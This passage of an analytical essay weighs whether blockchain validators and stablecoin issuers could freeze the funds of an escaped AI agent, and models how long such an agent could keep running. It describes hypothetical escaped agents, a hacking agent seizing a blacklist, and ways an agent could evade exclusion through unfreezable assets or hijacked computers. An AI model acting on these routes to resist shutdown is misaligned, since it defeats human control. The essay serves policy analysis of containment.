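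The effect on trust is less clear. Elem and Talmon expect even an unused emergency power to lower trust, but many of Drift's customers were angry that Circle had not used its power to freeze USDC. Kubinec quotes a Solana marketer who exchanged $45,000 of USDC for USDT and compared the choice to voting. But Tether had just offered Drift up to $127.5 million, so the marketer may have been rewarding that offer as much as Tether's willingness to freeze. USDC remained far more common than USDT on Solana.

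Freezing an AI agent would also set the precedent that believers in "code is law" fear. Validators who froze an agent for one government could still refuse the next, but they could no longer say that the network couldn't do it. Governments surely disagree about who counts as a criminal, and Tether, for example, works with more than 310 agencies in 62 jurisdictions.

Companies have already used these powers in disputes unrelated to theft from a network's users. Elem and Talmon list World Liberty Financial's blacklisting of $107 million in tokens belonging to Justin Sun. Sun had already lost the use of a large holding in 2020, when the Steem witnesses froze his stake.

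Somebody could also steal these emergency powers. Elem and Talmon describe every emergency mechanism as an additional target for attack and abuse. They cite a study of 3,348 blockchain organisations that found widespread weaknesses in governance, including hidden back doors in contracts and malicious proposals. Neutron's attacker needed only about $20,000 worth of votes to take over contracts holding millions. A permanent blacklist built for use against AI agents would be a valuable target for an agent that was good at hacking, which could take it over and freeze its opponents' accounts.

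Supporters of intervention reply that a power can be narrow and temporary. Sui's upgrade allowed two fixed transactions, so a thief could not reuse it, and Berachain lifted its freeze after nine days. Elem and Talmon borrow a principle of legality from constitutional law, under which officials have only the emergency powers that the rules expressly give them. A network could apply this principle by naming the address, the evidence required and an expiry date in the measure.

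These limits would reduce the harm to bystanders and the damage a thief could do. They would do less to avoid setting a precedent, since a government could ask for its own narrow, temporary freeze. They are also better suited to recovering stolen funds than to excluding an agent that keeps earning money. Two transactions were enough to recover what the Cetus hacker had left on Sui, but validators trying to exclude an agent might have to approve a new measure every time someone identified another account. Repeated approvals would tempt them to make the power permanent.

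### How long the agent could keep running

Whether exclusion is worth these costs depends largely on the agent's finances. Let c be the daily cost of its computing, P the number of days it has already paid for, M the money it has beyond the reach of the freeze, and y its daily income from sources the freeze does not affect. It can keep running for T days, where

T = (M + cP) / (c − y), as long as y is less than c.

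An agent that spends $500 a day, has paid 30 days ahead and has saved $100,000 could run for 230 days with no income. If validators or an issuer froze $90,000 of its savings, that would fall to 50 days. If it also earned $300 a day that the freeze didn't touch, it could run for 125 days. If it earned $500 a day or more, the freeze would never shut it down.

Even then, the agent would lose the chance to grow. The frozen $90,000 would have paid for six more sets of servers like its own for a month. Marino and Juels argue that getting cryptocurrency is almost the same as getting resources in general. They note that METR's tests of whether a model could replicate itself include setting up a Bitcoin wallet.

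Nobody has these figures for a fully escaped agent, because none was known as of October 2026. If one appeared, investigators would first need to learn how it paid for its computers. If it lived on savings in one or two freezable coins, it could lose much of its money, so the willingness of issuers and validators to act would matter a great deal. If it held mainly bitcoin or ether, the outcome would depend on the communities most reluctant to intervene, as Marino and Juels fear. If it earned enough through banks or many networks, or ran on hijacked computers that cost it nothing, the IC3 researchers and Qureshi would be right to doubt that exclusion from one blockchain could stop it.
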